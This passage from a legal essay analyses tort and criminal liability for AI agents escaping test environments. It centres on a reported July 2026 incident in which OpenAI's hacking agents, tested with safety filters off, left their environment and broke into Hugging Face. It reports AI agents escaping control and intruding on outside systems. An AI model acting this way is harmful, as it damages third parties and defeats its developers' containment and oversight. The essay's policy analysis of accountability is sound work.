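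The financial risk of seeking an urgent order before trial also deters claimants, who normally have to promise to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to have been wrong. For a company the size of OpenAI, a few weeks without testing could cost more than most claimants own. Public authorities can often avoid giving that promise. This is one reason the attorneys general of Florida and California are better placed than a private company to seek orders against a developer, although they are doing so under American law.

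A court order is also directed at people. A judge can order a developer that has lost control of its agents to disconnect its servers, but not to direct the agents, because the developer can't do that. If the agents' weights are still on the developer's own machines, disconnecting those machines should be enough. If an agent has copied itself elsewhere, the judge would need to identify the owner of the machine it is running on.

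Rylands v Fletcher is useful to a drafter because it centres on an event, the escape, and makes the keeper's care irrelevant once the escape has caused damage. Lord Bingham's test of danger is also worth borrowing because it depends on how bad an escape would be, not how likely it was. But there is no claim without damage. If agents broke out of their test environment, spent a week on the internet and stopped before they hurt anyone, the developer would owe no damages under the rule and have no duty under it to report the escape.

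## Treating advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity

Under Rylands v Fletcher, an English claimant has to show that a dangerous thing escaped from the defendant's land and harmed the claimant's own. American courts have mostly dropped both requirements and ask instead whether the defendant was carrying on an abnormally dangerous activity, meaning an uncommon one that stays highly risky even when done carefully. If so, the defendant is liable for the physical harm that results, even if nobody was careless.

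### From the escape to the activity

American judges at first resisted the English rule. In Losee v Buchanan (1873), a New York court refused to apply it to a steam boiler that had exploded and flown onto a neighbour's property, reasoning that people who benefit from machines must accept some accidental damage from them. Blasting was an exception, because rock thrown onto a neighbour's land resembled a trespass. A New York contractor therefore had to pay without proof of fault if his dynamite threw stones at a house, but if the shock cracked its walls, the owner had to prove fault. The state's highest court abandoned this distinction in Spano v Perini (1969), after tunnel builders had set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage in Brooklyn. It held that blasting was dangerous enough to make the blaster liable without proof of fault, even if no debris had landed on the damaged property.

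Most American courts now start from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. A Restatement binds nobody until a court adopts it. Section 520 of the Second Restatement (1977) gives six factors, which Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, quotes in full. They are:

1. a high degree of risk of some harm to other people, their land or their movable property;
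2. the likelihood that the harm will be great;
3. the inability to eliminate the risk by taking reasonable care;
4. the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage;
5. the inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it is carried on;
6. the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The judge, not the jury, weighs these factors, and no single factor has to be decisive. Section 20 of the Third Restatement (2010) replaces them with two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Place and social value are no longer separate factors. Physical harm means injury to a person's body or damage to land or tangible property.

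Blasting meets both requirements for an abnormally dangerous activity, since rock can fly further than an expert expects and few people use dynamite. Driving kills far more people, but nearly everyone drives, so an injured pedestrian has to prove the driver was careless.

Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity covers only harm from the risks that make the activity abnormally dangerous. In Foster v Preston Mill (1954), blasting frightened the mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. The Washington court refused to hold the blaster strictly liable, because the risk of upsetting mink is not what makes blasting abnormally dangerous. Similarly, a claimant might persuade a judge that an AI system is abnormally dangerous because it could kill thousands of people, and still lose a strict liability claim over a stolen dataset.

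In Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*, a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand must compensate you even if they took reasonable precautions. This rule for wild animals is an attractive model for AI agents because a tiger's keeper cannot avoid liability by saying that the tiger acted by itself. The rule for domestic animals may be more useful to a drafter. Under the Restatements, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if they knew or had reason to know that this dog was unusually dangerous. A similar rule for AI would leave most models under negligence and make a developer strictly liable once it had reason to know that a particular model broke out of test environments. The signs that OpenAI missed in the weeks before July would then count against it.

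The comparison with tigers has limits because people know how tigers behave, while a developer may run a new model partly to find out what it does. Unlike a tiger, a model can also run in many places at once.

### Hacking tests under section 20

A claimant might argue that testing hacking agents with their safety filters off, as OpenAI did in July 2026, is abnormally dangerous under section 20.

The risk of a break-in is easy to foresee. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. The risk of physical harm is harder to prove. Hospitals and power stations run on computers that an agent could disrupt, but the agents in July took test answers. The claimant would need experts to explain how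 a similar escape could injure people and how likely that was.

The claimant must also show that the risk remains when people are careful. In Indiana Harbor Belt v American Cyanamid (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car, and the clean-up cost the railway company almost $1 million. Judge Posner refused to hold the chemical's shipper strictly liable, reasoning that tank cars leak because of careless maintenance or inspection, which negligence law can deal with. A developer could say the same about a badly isolated test environment. That argument would be uncomfortable for OpenAI, though, because saying that better isolation would have worked goes a long way towards admitting negligence. Under section 20, the risk must also remain when *everyone* takes reasonable care, including the owners of the systems that an agent enters. Careful owners might have secured the credentials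 that the agents used to enter outside accounts.

OpenAI's claim that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem gives it limited help in arguing common usage. In Luthringer v Moore (1948), California's Supreme Court held a fumigator strictly liable for a leak of cyanide gas because the general public did not use the gas, although fumigators used it routinely. Similarly, only a few companies could run 1,200 hacking agents at once. A developer would compare AI to electricity, whose transmission the commentary to the Third Restatement treats as common usage because almost everyone uses electricity, even though few companies supply it. The answer depends on whether the judge defines the activity as "running AI models" or as "testing hacking agents without filters". The narrower description seems fairer, since it describes what created the danger. Even the narrower activity may become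 common, however, because Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers. Under section 20, common usage is a complete bar to strict liability.

This makes no practical difference to Hugging Face, which suffered no physical harm. It rebuilt machines to remove an intruder, not because the hardware was damaged. The California Supreme Court held in Intel v Hamidi (2003) that a former employee who sent thousands of unwanted emails through Intel's system had not committed a trespass, since he had neither damaged nor impaired the computers. Hugging Face would therefore get past the English requirements of escape and land but lose for lack of physical harm.

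### The case for strict liability

Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues from economics. When a company sells an AI product, the price does not reflect the risk to people other than the buyer and seller. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), he says that a company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to weigh that risk. The developer, rather than the government, then has to work out how to make a model safe, which Weil thinks nobody knows yet. The developer might decide to wait six months for better tools. He would also keep regulation, as long as the statute says that it does not displace liability.

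Strict liability matters to this argument because Weil sees two gaps in negligence. First, a negligence claimant has to name a precaution the developer should have taken, and there may be none if the harm came from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent. Second, the claimant must prove that the carelessness caused the injury, for example by showing that a test the developer skipped would have revealed the fault.

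Weil thinks that a court convinced of a significant risk of human extinction should extend the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities to training and deploying advanced AI systems. He doesn't claim that courts would reach this result by applying existing doctrine mechanically.

Henson compares AI with nuclear power, another technology whose makers admitted that they did not fully understand the harm it could do. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each nuclear operator must buy insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every operator pays a share of the rest, up to a limit. After a serious enough accident, the operators also give up their defences, so a victim needs to prove only causation and damage. Henson wants a similar arrangement for AI, with strict liability for injury to people, land or personal property.

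Henson's main example is weaker than her analogy. It is a program that selects patients for extra medical care and has preferred White patients to Black ones. That is a serious injustice, but the program is widely used, and an abnormally dangerous activity must not be in common usage. Henson recognises the difficulty and would remove both common usage and place from the test for AI. A legislature could do that, but a court following section 20 could not. Price-Anderson's limit on payments would also leave the largest losses with the victims or the government.

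Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI should be subject to strict liability, as blasting and nuclear waste are. He says it creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, because guardrails on such complex systems will always be imperfect. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from reading cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care means. He suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person using it jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could recover the whole loss from either.

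Porcaro calls the OpenAI case a perfect example, but the facts he cites are that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards and didn't know for nearly a week that it was responsible. Those facts suggest carelessness. A better example would be an escape from a test that the developer had isolated and monitored as well as anyone could. Porcaro acknowledges the other weakness, that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical harm and not to data theft, and he suggests that state legislatures might act instead.

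A legislature could start from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states published in July by an organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI. The bill declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous, so judges don't have to apply the Restatement. It also bars the defence that the model acted autonomously, and voids contracts that pass a developer's liability on to its customers. But liability starts only when a model has killed at least 100 people, seriously injured or sickened 500, done more than $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The disruption provision is the closest to an event trigger because it doesn't require casualties. A developer would still not be liable if its agent got into a power company's network without disrupting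 it.

### Negligence with a malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale, would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. A claimant who shows that a model malfunctioned, meaning that it behaved in a clearly flawed way, could put the case to a jury without any other evidence of carelessness. The jury could then infer that the developer had been careless, though the developer could argue otherwise. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken care. He suggests that any behaviour that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a human had done it should count as a malfunction. The July break-in would probably qualify. The rule would also help claimants who cannot find an expert witness, since many people with the necessary knowledge have worked for the large AI companies or depend on them for access to models.

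His main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm their systems cause without rewarding them for all the good. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever somebody used an answer to hurt themselves, it would train the chatbot to refuse too often, and many people with innocent questions would get no answer. Defenders of strict liability reply that governments can subsidise useful technology, but a general subsidy would not change the developer's reasons for refusing those questions.

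This argument is good for chatbots but much weaker for escapes. Nobody outside OpenAI was relying on its agents to escape. The public does gain from knowing what a model can do, and a developer afraid of liability might run fewer tests, but it could also isolate its tests better. Ramakrishnan also points out that courts do not hold gun sellers strictly liable for what buyers do with the guns. That does not apply to a developer testing its own agents, because the developer is more like the blaster than the shop that sold the dynamite.

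Ramakrishnan also disputes the first of Weil's gaps. He says courts can find that it was careless to do something at all, and cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. An AI developer that released a model knowing it could not control the danger would risk punitive damages. He is probably right about reckless projects. But if a careful developer's agent escapes anyway, the victim bears the loss under negligence, while the developer bears it under strict liability. The two sides disagree about very little else in escape cases, because a careless developer should be liable under either rule.

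A malfunction rule could penalise the developers that try hardest. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns of a "perfection tax" in product liability. Developers usually write AI safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash", so every crash counts as a malfunction, however good the design. A test environment is meant to contain the model, so every escape would likewise count as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan's rule is milder, since a malfunction only lets the jury infer carelessness. A rule based on whether a human would have committed a crime would also apply to a developer that had no test environment.

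Negligence has the same problem as strict liability in an incident like Hugging Face's. Ramakrishnan imagines a faulty model that repeatedly gets into someone's online database without damaging it, and the owner spends heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. He concludes that tort law offers the owner no remedy. To help, a court would have to create a new duty of care, taking its content from the federal computer crime statute.

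His most technical argument concerns companies that cannot pay for the damage they cause. Suppose a developer owns less than $1 trillion and can release a model in a way that carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer choice at least improves its chances of persuading a jury that it was careful.

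Ramakrishnan's second, more detailed example is a company with assets of $5 billion that might cause a disaster costing $200 billion. The company can choose among three safety regimes, each of which reduces the chance of the disaster. The table's last two columns add the cost of safety to the expected loss, first for the company under strict liability, which can lose no more than its $5 billion, and then for society as a whole.

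| Spending on safety | Chance of the disaster | Company's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would be best off if the company spent $200 million, but under strict liability the company spends $10 million, because that is cheapest for it. Negligence does better if a court would accept the $50 million regime as reasonable care, since the company can then spend $50 million and expect to owe nothing. If the court insisted on the $200 million regime, the company would do best to spend $10 million and risk liability, because it expects to lose only $100 million even with no precautions. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the company a significant incentive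 to adopt the $200 million regime, but on his own figures the incentive is too small to make it do so.

He accepts that no liability rule solves this, and adds that liability gives a developer a reason not to investigate, since its findings may become evidence against it. He therefore wants independent inspectors with legal powers in place before anything goes wrong, and suggests extra damages for a developer that did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose an incident. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would let the rule vary with the type of harm. An escape from a hacking test is one of the better candidates for strict liability, because the developer chooses the test, builds the environment and holds all the records.

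### Paying for a disaster that did not happen

Weil would collect the money before a disaster, because the company responsible might be unable to pay afterwards. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had compensated their families. He told Filan that insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion. He would start with a low estimate of how much harm is insurable and let a company prove that it could buy more cover.

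Weil would then use punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that a court can compensate, in a way that suggests things could have gone much worse. The jury would estimate how likely the worse outcome was and how bad it would have been, and multiply the two. The company would pay that amount as well as compensating the victim. According to Weil's post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

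In the interview he supposes a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion at $10 million a life, the rough figure that Filan attributes to American regulators. Extinction is a hundred times less likely but amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion. Courts generally value a life at less than regulators do, but the award would still depend almost entirely on the estimated probability of extinction, which is the least certain number in the case.

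Weil would award more in punitive damages where the precautions that could have prevented the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. Otherwise companies might learn to prevent the embarrassing small accidents, which serve as warnings, without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil acknowledges that problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and relies on this part of his formula to deal with it. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also proposes compulsory liability insurance and paying part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

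Existing law would obstruct much of this. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, so a careful developer would not owe them even where strict liability applied. The US Supreme Court said in State Farm v Campbell (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and in Philip Morris v Williams (2007) that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case. An older decision, TXO v Alliance (1993), helps Weil. The Court upheld a $10 million award to a claimant who had lost only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost far more if it had worked.

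Even if the courts accepted the whole proposal, they could award punitive damages only to someone who had won a claim for compensation. An escape that harms nobody gives no one such a claim, and a break-in that only copies data may not either. In those cases, a charge on the escape itself would have to replace punitive damages, and that would need a statute.

### An invented example

These figures are invented to show how large such a charge would have to be. Suppose that every escape from a company's test environment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, and that the company could pay at most $500 billion.

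- The expected harm from each escape is $10 trillion divided by 1,000, or $10 billion.
- The expected liability is $500 billion divided by 1,000, or $0.5 billion.
- The shortfall is $9.5 billion.

A charge of $9.5 billion for each escape, payable even when nobody is hurt, would close the gap. Suppose the company expects one escape next year and could halve the chance of it by spending $2 billion on better isolation. That improvement would reduce its expected liability by $0.25 billion without the charge and by $5 billion with it, so the improvement pays for itself only if the charge exists.

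This assumes that every escape is detected. If only half are, the company pays for one escape in two, and the charge must double to $19 billion. In general, the charge is the shortfall divided by the share of escapes detected. That share depends largely on the company, which runs the monitoring and would owe $19 billion whenever it found an escape. If the charge led it to look less hard and only one escape in ten was detected, the charge would have to rise to $95 billion, giving the company even more reason not to look. To prevent this, a statute would have to charge much less for an escape that the company reported promptly, or require somebody else to do the monitoring.

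The estimate of 1 in 1,000 would have to come from expert judgement about what the escaped model could do, what it could reach and how long it was out, because there have been too few escapes to support it. OpenAI has reported more than 80 losses of control, none of them catastrophic. If all of these were equally risky, 80 escapes without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of an escape causing one is below about 1 in 27. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such escapes, and the record might not apply to a more capable model. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts. The jury would have to decide what risk the developer should have seen when it chose to go ahead, with the failure itself as some evidence of that.

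An error by a factor of ten changes the charge by a factor of ten.

| Chance of the $10 trillion loss | Expected harm per escape | Expected liability | Charge with every escape detected | Charge with half detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.95 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | $19 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $5 billion | $95 billion | $190 billion |

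If the law sets the charge at $9.5 billion and the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the company overpays by $8.55 billion for each escape and may abandon tests that were worth running. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the charge falls $85.5 billion short of the expected harm from each escape. Weil doesn't think juries need to be precise, as long as their errors are not biased in one direction. That is reasonable if the errors are independent and there are many cases. But experts who rely on the same few studies may all be wrong in the same direction, and there may be very few cases.

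Charging the same amount for every escape would also be absurd. At $9.5 billion each, 80 escapes would cost $760 billion, more than the hypothetical company could pay. If each carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the company would have run a total risk of nearly 8%, and a sensible government would stop the testing instead of charging for it. Most escapes are surely much less dangerous than that, so the charge would have to vary with what the model could do and where it got to.

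In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil admits that estimating these risks is a "formidable epistemic challenge", but argues that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. He is right that nobody can decide how much to spend on safety without an estimate. But some policies depend on it much less than others. A financial charge that is ten times too high could close a laboratory, while a duty to report an escape costs about the same whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

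## Charging a developer with endangerment

Unlike tort law, criminal law can apply to an AI escape that hurts nobody. Drunk driving, for example, is a crime even if the driver hits no one. To charge an AI developer for such an escape, a prosecutor would need an offence that covers the kind of danger the developer created, and evidence of the state of mind the offence requires.

### Attacking people and endangering them

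The legal philosopher R. A. Duff, in *Criminalizing Endangerment* (2005), distinguished two kinds of criminal wrong. A person attacks an interest by acting in order to harm it, for example by shooting at someone or lying to get their money. A person endangers an interest by creating a significant risk of harm without intending the harm. Duff counts a risk as significant if it is a reason to avoid the act or to take precautions while doing it. A contract killer attacks his victim even if he feels no hatred, because he aims at the victim's death.

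The easiest way to tell an attack from endangerment is to ask whether the person has failed if no harm happens. An attacker who misses has failed, but someone who only endangered others may be relieved. By this test, OpenAI endangered Hugging Face in July 2026 but did not attack it, because OpenAI's evaluation would have gone to plan if the agents had stayed inside the test environment. The agents did something that looks like an attack, but no court can put them on trial. Attempt, the usual charge when somebody tries to do harm and fails, is a crime of attack, so it fits OpenAI's position badly.

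An attack requires an intention to harm, but a person can endanger others without noticing, so a legislature could make endangerment a crime of strict liability. Duff thinks that if criminal liability ought to depend on fault, recklessness is the natural standard. In his view, a culpable person shows indifference to other people's interests. He includes people who fail to notice the risk, so the warning signs OpenAI missed could count against it.

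Having something dangerous is not the same as endangering people with it. Duff gives the example of a sick person whose visitors might catch the disease. The patient endangers them only if he fails to do something he should do, such as isolating himself. Similarly, a developer that keeps a model capable of hacking endangers others when it runs the model with less isolation than it should. An endangerment offence for AI therefore depends on someone deciding how much isolation is required.

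Duff also points out that neither English nor American law has a general offence of endangerment to match the general offence of attempt. English law covers only particular ways of endangering people. American states that follow the Model Penal Code cover any reckless conduct that risks serious physical injury. Neither system makes it a crime to endanger property as such, although there are exceptions for dangers such as fires and explosions. This seriously limits the use of endangerment law for AI, because most of what the agents put at risk in July was data.

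### Drunk driving and poison in German law

German prosecutors can charge a drunk driver under either of two sections of the criminal code, which differ in how much danger the prosecutor must prove. Section 316 covers anyone who drives while too drunk to do so safely. The courts treat a blood alcohol level of 0.11% as conclusive proof of this, so a person who drives home at that level is guilty even if the road is empty. This is *abstract endangerment*. The legislature has decided that drunk driving is dangerous in general, so a driver cannot defend himself by showing that his own trip was safe.

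Section 315c applies if the drunk driver also endangers another person's life, health or valuable property. This is *concrete endangerment*, and the maximum sentence is five times as long. The prosecutor must identify the person or property, and German judges look for a near-accident, a situation in which only luck prevented the harm. The Federal Court of Justice decided in 1995 that riding with a driver who is too drunk to drive does not by itself put the passenger in concrete danger.

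The poison offence, section 330a, also requires concrete danger, so a release that endangers nobody is not covered, however careless it was. A person commits the offence by spreading or releasing substances that contain or can produce poison, if this puts one person in danger of death or serious damage to health, or a large number of people in danger of damage to health. Of the German offences, this one most resembles an AI escape, because poison keeps spreading after the person who released it can no longer stop it.

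An AI offence that followed the concrete model would need its own definition of a near-accident. Suppose an escaped agent enters a hospital's network and changes the settings on several ventilators, but a nurse happens to notice. Only luck saved the patients, so the developer put them in concrete danger. If the agent had only copied the hospital's records and left, a German judge would probably find no danger to anyone's life, though the developer would have lost control just as completely. Section 315c protects valuable property as well as people, so a drafter could add data and computer systems to the list. The Hugging Face break-in would then be more than a near-accident, because the agents took the data.

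### Reckless endangerment, catastrophe and toxic releases in American law

Many states have copied parts of the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Section 211.2, on reckless endangerment, makes it an offence to recklessly do something that puts, or may put, another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury. Under the Code, a person acts recklessly by consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, if doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave.

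The Code presumes recklessness and danger when somebody knowingly points a gun at another person, even if he thought it was unloaded. That presumption is hard to reconcile with the ordinary idea that danger is a matter of probability, because an unloaded gun cannot fire. *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* (2011) argues that probability cannot explain most of the offences modelled on section 211.2. Pennsylvania courts depart from the Code and require actual danger, so pointing an unloaded gun at somebody is not enough for endangerment.

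The same disagreement would arise over an escaped agent. If the developer's records showed afterwards that the agent never looked for a hospital or a power station, the defence would say that nobody's life was ever at risk. The prosecutor would answer that nobody could have known this while the agent was loose. The words "may put" in the Code support the prosecutor's argument, but a drafter who wants that result should state that the court must judge the danger by what people could have known at the time.

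Section 220.2 of the Code concerns catastrophes and contains three offences:

- causing a catastrophe by explosion, fire, flood, the release of poison gas or radioactive material, or any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage;
- recklessly creating a risk of catastrophe while using one of those means;
- knowingly or recklessly failing to take reasonable measures to prevent or lessen a catastrophe, if the person knows of a legal duty to take them, or did or agreed to the act that caused or threatens it.

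The Code does not define "catastrophe". Its list of means is open-ended, so software could qualify. The offence also covers "damage", so it does not depend entirely on injuries. Prosecutors can still be slow to use it before a disaster happens. In Pennsylvania, which adopted the section, they charged two men with risking a catastrophe only after a pier with a nightclub on it collapsed into the Delaware River in 2000, killing three women.

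The offence of failing to prevent a catastrophe is the most useful of the three for AI. The duty falls on whoever did the act that threatens the catastrophe, and it begins when the threat arises. A developer that knew its agents had got into a dam's controls, and left its servers running, could therefore commit the offence before any water escaped. But an escaped agent that threatened no catastrophe would not trigger the duty.

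The federal Clean Air Act makes it a crime to negligently release a listed hazardous substance into the air and negligently place someone in imminent danger of death or serious bodily injury. A more serious crime applies when the person knows of both the release and the danger. An AI version could replace the listed substances with a list of dangerous capabilities and the release with a loss of control.

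Two details of the knowing offence are worth copying. First, an individual is responsible only for what they actually knew or believed, but the prosecutor can prove this knowledge or belief with circumstantial evidence, including evidence that they took steps to avoid finding out. A developer therefore could not protect its managers by arranging for them never to see the monitoring reports. The offence would not reach a developer where nobody had thought to monitor, however, because failing to look is different from arranging not to know. Second, a release within the terms of a permit or an emissions standard is not a crime. That gives companies certainty, but only because a regulator has first decided how much pollution to allow.

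### The bacteria at the Science Museum

British health and safety law requires less proof of danger than any of these American offences. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires an employer to run its business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people outside its workforce to health or safety risks. Breaking this duty is a crime. The prosecutor does not have to prove fault, and a defendant who claims to have done everything reasonably practicable has to prove it.

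In the Science Museum case, inspectors found the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease in the water of the London museum's air-conditioning cooling towers. The museum argued that the prosecutor had to show that the bacteria had escaped into air the public could breathe. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 1993. It held that a "risk" is a possibility of danger, so the prosecutor did not have to prove that anybody had inhaled the bacteria, or even that the bacteria had left the towers.

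The risk must still be real. In R v Porter (2008), a jury convicted a head teacher under section 3 after a three-year-old died from jumping off steps in a school playground. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the Act does not cover the ordinary chance that a child will fall while playing. In R v Chargot, a case the same year about a fatal dumper truck accident, Lord Hope said that the Act is concerned with material risks and is not meant to eliminate all risk.

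Section 3 applies well beyond factories and museums. In 2007 a jury convicted London's police force under it for the operation in which officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man, on an Underground train. Inspectors, unlike prosecutors, can also issue a prohibition notice ordering an employer to stop an activity, without waiting for a trial, if they believe the activity carries a risk of serious personal injury.

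The offences differ in what the prosecutor has to prove and in how severely a court can punish the defendant.

| Offence | Danger the prosecutor must prove | Fault | Longest prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| German drunk driving (s. 316) | None beyond unfitness to drive | Intention or negligence | 1 year |
| German drunk driving that endangers someone (s. 315c) | Concrete danger to a person or valuable property | Intention, with a lower maximum for negligence | 5 years |
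| German release of poison (s. 330a) | Danger of death or serious damage to one person's health, or of damage to the health of many | Intention, with a lower maximum for negligence | 10 years |
| Reckless endangerment (Model Penal Code) | Actual or possible danger of death or serious injury | Recklessness | 1 year |
| Risking a catastrophe (Model Penal Code) | Risk of a catastrophe | Recklessness | 1 year |
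| Negligent release (Clean Air Act) | Imminent danger of death or serious injury | Negligence | 1 year |
| Knowing release (Clean Air Act) | Imminent danger of death or serious injury | Knowledge of the release and the danger | 15 years |
| Exposing the public to risk (UK, s. 3) | A material risk to health or safety | None | 2 years for an individual; a company pays an unlimited fine |

### The Hugging Face facts under three kinds of offence

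A charge of reckless endangerment over the July incident would probably fail, mainly because the incident threatened the private data of Hugging Face's staff and customers, not their lives. Even the people whose health information was on the hacked Australian website were not in danger of death. The prosecutor would have to argue that agents that could break into Hugging Face could also have broken into a hospital.

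Nobody knows how probable that was, but the law does not require the harm to be likely. In People v Hall (2000), a skier killed another man in a collision at Vail, and two lower courts dismissed the case partly because skiing too fast is unlikely to kill anyone. Colorado's Supreme Court reversed, holding that a risk can be substantial even if the chance of harm is far below 50%. A small chance of somebody dying in a hospital might therefore be enough, but the prosecutor would have to prove that there was such a chance. OpenAI's earlier losses of control would not help to prove this, because they caused no reported injury.

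The required state of mind would also be hard to prove. If OpenAI's staff understood the warning signs and set them aside, a jury might find them reckless about a break-in. But reckless endangerment requires recklessness about a risk of death or serious injury, and people who worried about stolen data may never have considered that risk. Charging the company itself would be even harder. Under the Model Penal Code, a company commits this kind of crime only if its board or a senior manager took part in it or recklessly tolerated it. An engineer's failure to pass on a warning would not be enough.

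Risking a catastrophe is slightly easier to charge because the offence covers widespread damage as well as injury. The prosecutor would still have to connect a break-in at one company to something a jury would call a catastrophe.

Section 3 would give a prosecutor a better chance, again supposing the companies were English. The prosecutor would not have to identify anyone in danger or prove what OpenAI knew. OpenAI's agents certainly left their test environment, whereas the museum's bacteria may never have left its cooling towers. OpenAI would then have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, and the missed warning signs would count heavily against it.

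The prosecution's weak point would be proving a risk to health or safety. The museum's bacteria were known to be dangerous because earlier outbreaks had killed people, but no escaped AI agent is known to have killed anyone. As in an American strict liability claim, experts would have to link the agents to physical injury, and OpenAI would compare the risk to that of the playground steps. If the experts were convincing, section 3 could apply even to an escape that never went beyond the developer's own computers, because the public would still have been at risk.

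No existing abstract endangerment offence covers what OpenAI did, apart perhaps from computer crimes. Suppose a legislature had made it a crime to test a model's hacking ability with its safety filters off unless an independent engineer had approved how the model was isolated. The prosecutor would have to prove that the filters were off, which OpenAI itself announced, and that no independent engineer had approved the isolation, which could be checked in documents. The offence would not require that anyone had been in danger, so the probability of harm would not be in dispute.

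However, this offence would be complete before any agent escaped. It would cover a developer whose agents never left an unsafe test environment, but not one whose agents escaped from an approved one. An abstract offence therefore punishes bad preparation and does not attach a duty to the loss of control itself. Germany's two drunk-driving offences are a possible model for combining abstract and concrete endangerment. A drafter could attach a modest penalty to unsafe testing and a much heavier one to unsafe testing that leads to an escape and puts people in danger.

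### When the danger is human extinction

People who fear that AI could kill everyone sometimes ask on internet forums whether building it is already a crime. They may imagine a company that knows its system could cause human extinction, means no harm and tells nobody outside. The usual answer is that American courts would not treat this as endangerment, because judges are willing to stop people from repeating conduct that has killed before, such as firing a gun towards a crowd or building a bridge from poor materials, but are unwilling to speculate about what might kill. On this view, a case would depend on whether building an advanced AI is similar enough to conduct that has killed before.

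The conclusion is probably right, but the main obstacle is proof rather than precedent, since nothing in section 211.2 limits it to known ways of killing people. The prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was substantial. Serious experts' estimates of extinction risk differ enormously, so a jury that heard both sides would have an obvious reason to doubt. An executive who sincerely thought the risk was negligible would also not be reckless. Executives who have publicly warned about extinction would find that defence harder to make, and would have to argue that the risk was worth taking, perhaps because a less careful competitor would otherwise have taken it.

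A prosecutor would do better to ignore extinction and allege a smaller danger that a jury can picture, such as an agent with access to a hospital's network. Reckless endangerment requires danger to only one person. Even then, prosecutors find it easier to act after a death. Florida's attorney general, for example, has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the use of ChatGPT to help plan a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people.

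A legislature could decide in advance that certain work is too dangerous to do without specified precautions, so that the danger need not be argued in court. Under drink-driving laws, for example, a drunk driver cannot call an expert to testify that drunk driving is safe. But legislatures had many road deaths to study when they wrote those laws. A legislature that banned some form of AI development because it might end humanity would have no such record, and would have to rely on the same disputed expert judgement as the jury.

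### Offences written for AI

In *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (2024), Sachoulidou explains why ordinary crimes of causing harm are hard to apply to AI. So many people design, train, produce and monitor a system that a court may be unable to say whose mistake caused the harm. As in tort, negligence is also hard to prove when a system learns and behaves unpredictably. She thinks a court should sometimes accept that nobody is responsible, because convicting whichever human happened to be nearby would violate the principle that punishment requires guilt.

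A new endangerment offence could avoid much of this. Sachoulidou reports a proposal by the German criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf to make it a crime to create or maintain a source of danger by releasing an AI system with unlimited possibilities for learning and insufficient safeguards. Because the wrong would be the release itself, the prosecutor would not have to prove that it caused any particular harm.

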